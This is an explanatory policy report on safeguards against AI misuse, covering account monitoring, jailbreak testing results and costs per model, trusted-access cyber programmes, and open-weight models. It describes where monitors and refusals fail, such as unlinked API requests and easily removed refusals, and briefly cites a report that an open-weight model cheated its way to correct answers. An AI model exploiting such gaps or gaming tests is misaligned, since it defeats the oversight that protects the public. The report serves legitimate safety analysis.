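Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. An account that asks for help testing hundreds of companies' software for flaws deserves attention, even though a single request of that kind is unremarkable. OpenAI uses signals from its monitoring to send accounts above a set risk level to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a person. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together, or to get practical biological help that the rules forbid, can lead to such a review.

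Recording failed attempts makes repeated tries risky for an attacker, because someone who needs 20 tries to get past a refusal leaves 19 failures on record. OpenAI relies on a similar argument in biology. It is less worried about a single harmful answer getting past its safeguards because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps, which gives the company repeated chances to notice. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where one answer containing a working exploit may be all an attacker needs.

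Account review fails when the company can't tell which requests came from the same person. An adversary may use several accounts, or reach the model through another company's product, where thousands of people appear to be one customer. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but customers don't have to use it. Some requests arrive through OpenAI's programming interface with nothing to link them to earlier ones. OpenAI says its system for catching unauthorised actions by Astra can't join such requests into one history, and reviewers looking for misuse presumably have the same problem.

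### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false flags if the behaviour it is meant to catch is rare enough. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning serious harm. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others. That gives 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

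Suppose the company then runs another check on the flagged accounts, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. If the check's mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 86 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones remain, so 46% of the remaining flags are right. At half an hour per account, a human reviewer would need about 5,000 hours to examine every account the detector flagged, but only about 93 hours to examine those left after the extra check.

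| Checks used | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector, then an independent check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Detector, then a check that repeats 20% of its false flags | About 86 | About 2,000 | 4% |

The last row shows why independence matters. Professional security testers write exploit code, so a detector that scans their conversations may flag them as criminals. A second check on the same conversations is likely to make the same mistake. A check that used different evidence, such as proof that the system's owner had agreed to the test, would do better.

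Correlated errors also weaken safeguards meant to back each other up. If a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and a classifier independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the classifier instead misses half of the requests that the model failed to refuse, 5% get through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Separate training should help, but the two may still learn from similar examples, so multiplying their error rates could underestimate how many harmful requests get past both.

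The outcome also depends heavily on how common the misuse is. With 10,000 malicious accounts among the 10 million, about 49% of the accounts flagged by the detector alone would be malicious. Detection by account may therefore work better against common abuse such as fraud than against the rare user who wants to build a biological weapon.

### Suspension and shared warnings

A company's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. Closing 10,095 accounts to stop 95 people would be a bad policy, but the company could reasonably watch all the accounts more closely. OpenAI can add monitoring, block more of an account's requests, restrict access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. It also trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky. In cybersecurity,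 this setting blocks most of the dual-use help that other users get.

OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Attackers can also easily get around a suspension, as Anthropic found when the operator of the chikungunya platform came back within days. Suspension still slows the attacker down, and a company that recognises the returning user can learn how that person operates.

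Sharing information with other companies makes it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere. A company can pass on signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses or payment details behind a banned account, and the others can look for them in their own records.

RAND (2026), a US research organisation, argues that companies and governments need shared systems for detecting misuse in biology, because patterns that look harmless separately may form a clear warning together. It recommends nine measures in combination, including real-time monitoring of model use and shared warnings. Restrictions may be enough to stop a lone individual with few resources, but RAND expects a well-funded group or a state to get round them, so it also wants to make such actors more likely to be caught. It describes today's safeguards as fragmented and warns that several of its measures would lose their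 effect if the United States acted alone.

Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If a company passed on every flag from the detector in the example, about 10,000 innocent people might lose access to several services at once. Even after the extra check, more than half of the flags would be wrong. A company should therefore confirm a case before it names anyone to its competitors. It can share details of a new jailbreak sooner, because that doesn't involve accusing anyone. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

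### A minimum standard for safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI systems, published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, written by Timm and colleagues. It lists publicly known kinds of jailbreak and requires that none of them, alone or in easily found combinations, reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to prioritise its developer's rules over a user's instructions.

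The standard applies to frontier models without requiring a capability test first, so in that respect it is a baseline safeguard. But it seems to leave out the smaller models that the same companies host. Its requirements are also the same for every model it covers, so it doesn't specify how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to decide this, or even to judge whether a developer's safeguards work.

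FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies with 1,000 random combinations of the listed techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one field. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend on random search to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attempts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
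|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Fable and Sol could still be vulnerable despite the zeros. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would find none of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work better against well-defended models. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. But Timm and colleagues did not test whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a successful jailbreak may not always have given an attacker useful help.

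None of these limitations could plausibly explain such a large gap between companies. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI flagships also withstood every attack, so the gap isn't due to one good release. The results match what the companies had published a year earlier. At that time, Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI had given a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they worked, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards and xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

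Timm and colleagues credit the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. This partly supports thresholds, because those were among the first models that the two companies said might be dangerous in biology. A finding about capability therefore prompted much of the investment that a common standard could now require of everyone.

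A more capable model can also have weaker protection than its predecessor. On a security index from F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, while the less capable Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. In a later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scored 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The index uses different attacks from FAR.AI's tests, so Grok 4.7 might not pass those, but the rise suggests that a developer can close much of the gap within months and that the July ranking may no longer be current.

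### Displacement

An adversary blocked by one service can try another. This displacement limits what a single company can achieve. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) argues that a safeguard at one company is insufficient if the same request succeeds elsewhere.

An attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and would be equally happy with any of the four models would pay $58 to break Grok 4.5, the cheapest option. If Anthropic made Fable twice as hard to break, the attacker would still pay $58. If xAI brought Grok up to Fable's level, the price would rise only to $278, because Gemini would then be the cheapest. The attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 only if both xAI and Google improved their safeguards. Money spent on safeguards therefore does the most good at the least protected service, and a common baseline directs effort there.

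Models aren't equally useful, and moving between them takes time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how a blocked attacker may find a poorly protected model, but may first give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention. The scientist in Anthropic's avian influenza case moved to weaker models and, in the company's judgement, got much less help from them. Displacement therefore does the most damage when a poorly protected model is about as capable as a well-protected one.

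Stein-Perlman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers misuse through hosted models a fairly small problem, partly because a company only has to ensure that its model helps attackers no more than the open-weight models, stolen models and weakly safeguarded services they can already use. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and if every company accepts it, none has a reason to make its safeguards stronger than those of the weakest service.

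Company policies have allowed for such reasoning. In August 2025, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the company might make its safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A baseline that binds every company removes this excuse, at least for hosted services. FAR.AI suggests that governments could begin by requiring its standard when they buy AI systems. That would put pressure on companies that want public contracts but have little effect on those that don't.

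### The burden on legitimate users

Researchers and defenders have good reason to object to always-on filters. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks in which a defender needs a working demonstration of a flaw. Astra completed only 2.4% of them with its standard safeguards, but it completes most of them when OpenAI loosens the restrictions for verified users.

Applying Anderljung and Hazell's formula to the SecureBio results shows when stricter filtering is worthwhile. Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Sol did and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 4.5. With one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if the average misuse does at least 2,200 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. That could well be true of a model that can help design a pathogen, but it is unlikely for one that gives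 its user little more than a textbook would. Applying Astra's biology settings to every small model would therefore probably do more harm than good.

Checks also add proportionally more to the cost of running weak models, which are cheaper to run. A check that costs a tenth of a cent per message adds 2% to the cost of a five-cent answer, but doubles the cost of an answer that costs a tenth of a cent. Small developers face fixed costs as well. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Testing against FAR.AI's standard should be far cheaper, since the standard covers only known, static attacks, and random search exposed vulnerabilities in the weakest models for a few hundred dollars or less.

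These are good arguments against strict blocking everywhere, but they have less force against monitoring. A false block stops somebody's work, whereas a false flag may not affect the user at all if it only leads to another automated check. A developer could run a fast classifier on all its hosted models, count the worrying conversations for each account, and refuse only plainly harmful requests on weaker models. It could block dual-use requests only on stronger models or for accounts with a worrying record. OpenAI already separates monitoring from blocking to some extent, since it scans every conversation with Astra but applies its strictest refusals only to some accounts.

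Monitoring without blocking also has drawbacks. The company has to keep records of what people say to its models. Many users would prefer it didn't, and some business customers have agreements that prohibit storing their data. The company may also discover an attack only after the user has what they need. That delay matters less with a weak model, because a single answer rarely makes much difference, but the company still has to assign someone to read the alerts.

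## Deciding access by who the user is

A filter that checks only the request often can't distinguish a defender from a criminal. Under trusted access, a developer gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public, so the help a user gets depends on who they are and why they are asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run large programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. Defenders need them because ordinary models have become restrictive. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that even the company's best public models block most cyber work.

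### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, begins with an identity check. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

The applicant then shows a legitimate need. For defensive work, a description of the job and some basic account security are enough. A firm that wants to simulate attacks needs more, such as a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

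Approval gives a user access to specific abilities. Anthropic loosens only its cyber safeguards, so the usual biology filters still apply to a user approved for cyber work. At OpenAI, the user also has to turn on the looser setting, which is off by default.

Anthropic keeps records of what approved users do. For its Mythos models, it keeps them for 30 days by default, though some customers with confidential data are exempt. If the company sees activity that breaks its rules, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

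The weakest part of this procedure is checking how the applicant intends to use the access. A passport shows who someone is, and an accreditation shows that a firm does this kind of work, but neither shows whose network the firm will attack, so the developer relies on the applicant's word and on monitoring.

### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 and divided it into Blue and Red tiers in August. Anthropic ran two programmes for six months before merging them in October. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, its family of models most capable at hacking, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on its other models. The table shows the tiers at the end of November.

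| Tier | Who can apply | Abilities unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults with a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals in defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Penetration testing and exploit development, with fewer refusals on Astra and access to specialised cyber models |
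| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |

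OpenAI says Daybreak has "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic's last published figure seems to be from June, when Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations. Neither company gives a count for each tier.

The lower tiers unlock very little offensive ability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

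OpenAI's tests in August showed the same jump. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests from ordinary users and 2% from Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model that Red users get, answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Both tests concentrated on offensive work, so they provide little evidence of how much the lower tiers help with malware analysis or incident response.

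Anthropic also released one model under two names, with Fable 5 going to the public in June and Mythos 5 going to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how the system passed high-risk questions about hacking or biology from Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The arrangement continues with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and biologists can apply for the unrestricted version through a separate verification programme.

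This lets Anthropic give the public most of a model's abilities. But the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards block them, so a jailbreak of Fable could give an attacker some of the abilities Mythos users have.

### The case for a head start

Supporters of early access expect dangerous abilities to spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. Defenders with early access can use such a model to remove flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

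Defenders have found many flaws, with Glasswing members verifying at least 129,000 between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. That estimate is an extrapolation by a company with an interest in the answer.

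The number of attacks this prevented is much harder to estimate. Attackers might never have found most of these flaws, and they can exploit a flaw until someone repairs it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to find and fix their flaws. Suppose a company takes two months to find its serious flaws and another six to repair them. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, they could have up to two months to exploit the flaws that remain.

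The argument for early access is weaker for biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks might have been enough for defenders to patch important software, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer to prepare. Early access could still help a vaccine researcher, but it can't give a country time to build its defences.

### How wide should access be?

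In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how widely to grant access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. A week later, OpenAI said it would extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

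OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that a company should grant access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, rather than decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Every organisation with a network needs defending, and attackers were already using weaker models.

Anthropic replied in June that nobody, itself included, had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to allow the general release of such abilities. But it agreed that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access eventually. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about how quickly to widen access.

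They were also talking about different models. OpenAI's offer to thousands of people mostly meant fewer refusals on existing models. OpenAI initially limited its more permissive new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. That was closer to Anthropic's approach than the public argument suggested.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year one approved user in 10,000 misuses their access or loses it to an attacker. A programme with 5,000 users would average one case every two years, and a programme with 500,000 would average 50 a year.

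The larger programme also protects more systems, so narrow access makes sense only if the first members matter much more than the later ones, as they probably do early on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The difference in importance shrinks as a programme admits more members, and the makers of widely used software can't fix a badly configured network at a small hospital.

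Since the spring, the two companies' access policies have become more alike. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and in October it opened its lowest tier to individuals, aiming to decide on applications within two days. OpenAI has admitted more people but become stricter with its best models. When it restricted Astra's cyber abilities in September, it said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but on 21 November its help page still listed Astra with standard safeguards for Blue users. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November, requires separate approval even for Red customers.

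### Stolen access and insiders

A small group in a private online forum reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group had used it regularly since, though not for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

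If the report is right, careful vetting of the 50 official partners could not have stopped the intruders, because they never applied for access. Even a narrow programme has contractors, cloud accounts and employees, and an attacker can get in through any one of them.

Both companies have since tightened account security. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Since October, OpenAI has required individual members to have a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts programmed requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

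These measures make a stolen password or key less useful, but a thief can still exploit it. If the owner replaces a key every week, a key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another three and a half days on average, which is longer than Astra needed for its browser attack.

Security keys don't stop an approved employee who turns to crime. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers and limits how many people in each organisation can use those tiers. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

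The developer has to use monitoring to catch any misusers who pass vetting. Monitoring vetted users well is harder than monitoring the public, because professional testers' normal work looks suspicious and the developer usually can't see whether a target's owner agreed to a test.

Checking who users are may work less well in biology, because some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases could probably have proved their profession to a verification programme.

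### Who is left out

Individuals can't apply for the upper tier at OpenAI or for either upper tier at Anthropic. An independent tester who does the same work as a large firm therefore gets much less help. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This objection is serious because the scheme's main purpose is to put defenders ahead.

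Even an approved organisation may not be able to afford to search its software for flaws. The Vanguard USA relays a report that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or about $1,300 each. A village water utility can't afford the kind of search that a technology company can easily pay for.

OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* lists water and electricity systems, local governments and community banks among the priorities. Anthropic has a $35 million credit fund for open-source software. Credits reduce the bill, but they don't supply staff who can act on the results. OpenAI does also offer some training and technical help, though.

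Another option is to give small organisations the model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a suggested repair or an alert, so the customer can't ask it for an exploit. This suits small organisations, since few of them want to direct a hacking model themselves. But anyone who reads a report of a flaw learns where to attack, so the developer still has to check that customers scan only their own code. That is difficult to check for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code.

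There is little evidence either way for poorer countries. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June were based in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to go much further, but neither company publishes its members by country. Requiring formal certificates probably favours places with a large security industry. Politics can also exclude foreign defenders. After the US government suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June, the company restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations.

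### Who chooses the defenders

Axios reported that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Security companies had reason to, because a firm with a better model can find flaws that its competitors miss. OpenAI also lets selected firms, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, build its cyber models into products they sell. Restricting access for safety therefore also affects which firms win business, and the developer deciding whom to admit earns money from those customers.

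Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot. An accredited firm that Anthropic turned down could cite the criteria and ask why. But both companies warn that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and neither company's guidance for applicants describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days.

Governments could provide a check, but they may also become another gatekeeper. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that the US administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, without a clear legal basis for either step. He accepts that governments have real security reasons to intervene, but he worries that a series of such decisions will leave intelligence agencies and political appointees in control of who may use the best systems. He wants Congress, civilian agencies and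 independent evaluators to share that power.

### Where the capability judgement comes back in

OpenAI wrote in April that "safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were using better scaffolds and more computation to get more out of existing models. Trusted access looks like a good answer to that problem, since an identity check works the same way however a model scores on capability tests.

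But the check matters only for abilities that the developer has decided to withhold. A Daybreak Blue member gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but no change on Astra. The person and the purpose are the same, so the difference comes from OpenAI's judgement of the models. In September, OpenAI tied the limits on Astra directly to the finding that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

Anthropic's tiers depend less on ratings of particular models. Each tier permits certain kinds of work across Anthropic's recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so a user with Red Team Access can develop exploits on any of the three. A small mistake in comparing Opus with Mythos would therefore change little. Still, Anthropic had to decide at some point that exploit development was dangerous enough to block for everyone else.

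If a developer underestimates a model and leaves such an ability open to the public, an adversary can use it without an identity check. The approved defenders would lose their head start, and the developer might not know it.

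## When the attacker runs the model: open weights and rented computing

A developer that underestimates a hosted model's capabilities can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Classifiers and account reviews run on the developer's servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't need.

Developers train refusals into a model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes them, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken the refusals while keeping most of the model's other abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against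 Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published these results for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Irregular got similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Release is also very hard to reverse. If Zhipu AI deleted GLM-5.3 from its website, people would keep sharing the copies they have. The company can't fix a newly discovered jailbreak in those copies or see what anyone does with them. If somebody publishes a better scaffold next year, anyone with a copy can use it. The risk of releasing a model's weights therefore depends on what users later learn to do with the model, as well as on what it could do in the developer's own tests.

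A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for DALL-E 2. A user then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing the model's refusals. Filtering the data seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already has much of what an attacker needs. AISI says no current approach guarantees safety for open-weight models, although combining several could reduce the risk.

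### How far behind are open models?

If the most dangerous models are closed, society has until open models catch up to prepare for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

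The lag may be different for hacking. The newest of these estimates, published in October, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a separate Epoch index for cyber abilities.

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months and 5 months |
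| AISI, July 2026 | A long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap was closing on its tests. Barry's figure is longer than most of AISI's, but it comes from different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

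The lag also depends on the skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Barry's index implies a longer lag, because it puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from about January or February. Both results could be right, since writing exploits is only one part of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits.

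Published tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then be nearly eight. But some private testers reach open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Irregular found another distortion when it tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code memorized in training. Closed models do this too, so correcting for it might not change the lag much.

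Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable planning assumption for hacking. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, and none of these estimates measures help with biological weapons, so a government can't use them to predict how long it has to prepare for an open model with dangerous biological skills.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

Policies that try to keep dangerous models out of attackers' hands become harder to sustain over time. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the best model at any given moment, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models cost more to train every year. The first model with a given capability may be extremely expensive, but later developers can match it for less and less.

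Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model today costs $100 million to train. Each year, the cost of training the best model triples, and the cost of matching today's model falls by two-thirds. After four years, the best model costs $8.1 billion to train, while a model as good as today's costs about $1.2 million. A government that could keep track of every company able to spend $8.1 billion would struggle to do the same for everyone able to spend $1.2 million.

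Running costs fall as well. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI notes that real costs may differ. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

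Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor uranium because a bomb takes a lot of it, and enriching it takes specialised plants. If the amount needed kept shrinking, they would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In her view, trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists permanently would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed doing this by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and adding safeguards. She accepts that each measure may be useful but thinks preventing access indefinitely is the wrong goal.

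OpenAI's High and Critical levels for misuse describe fixed capabilities. When a closed model reaches one of these levels and its developer adds safeguards, those safeguards prevent easy access to the capability only until someone releases an open model that also has it. So even a threshold that works perfectly at the closed developers only delays attackers.

### What a delay is worth

Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. A simple way to express its value is:

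Months of exposure = months needed to prepare − months of warning before the closed model arrives − months until open models catch up

Suppose software companies need nine months to prepare for a new hacking ability. If tests give two months' warning and open models take six months to catch up, the companies are exposed for one month. If the threat is biological and preparation takes three years, the same warning and lag leave 28 months of exposure. Delaying open release by another month would eliminate the exposure in the first case and reduce it to 27 months in the second, though a month without an open model that poses a biological threat could still be worth having.

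The formula assumes that preparation starts with the warning. If nobody prepares, a longer delay only postpones the exposure. Toner therefore wants to extend the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner and temporarily holding back open-weight models that have them, and then to use it for ambitious defensive projects.

The months since April show why defenders' use of the buffer matters so much. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software first, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, then tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the buffer to find flaws but deliver the fixes slowly may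 show attackers where to look.

Toner admits that adaptation could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking. The evidence on scaffolds and larger computing budgets makes the second danger quite plausible. It would leave no buffer, because attackers would already have the model when it gained the ability.

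### What computing providers can see

An attacker who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. Some attackers use a company that hosts open models, and that company can filter requests and review accounts just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Others rent the chips and install the model themselves. The company renting out the chips has the customer's name, billing records and a record of how heavily the chips are used, but it normally can't see the model's inputs or outputs.

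*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI while people are using it. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (two to three years away) and "requires R&D" (five to ten years) to "speculative". A rating of "currently deployable" means that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that it would stop a determined attacker. The table applies the ratings to three measures providers could take.

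| Measure | Signal | Ansari's rating | Privacy cost | Effect of cheaper, more efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Who is renting, and for what stated purpose | Currently deployable for account identity and request tracing | Every customer hands over documents, including the innocent | Attacks fall below any spending level that triggers a check |
| Look for unusual use | Sudden or sustained heavy computing | Currently deployable for counting tokens, near-term for classifying the type of work, speculative for measuring power use per request | Providers learn about customers' activity but don't read their text | Attacks need less computing and stand out less |
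| Inspect content | Prompts and answers about a specific harm | Currently deployable for filtering outputs on hosted models | Highest, since software reads what customers write | The signal stays as clear, but more attackers can move to their own machines |

Account identity in this sense falls short of a full check on who owns a company and what it wants the chips for. In a companion taxonomy, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates such checks as near-term. Each provider could do them easily enough, but a customer turned away by one can split the work among several others. Goemans and colleagues add that critics have judged these checks incompatible with privacy rules.

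The falling cost of a fixed capability seriously weakens any check that applies only above a certain level of spending. If a provider verifies everyone who spends more than $10,000 a month, it will catch an attack that needs $27,000 of computing. A year later, falling prices could bring the same attack down to about $1,000, and the check would miss it. The provider could lower the limit to $1,000, but it would then have to verify a great many small businesses. Verifying every customer avoids the problem but intrudes on privacy the most.

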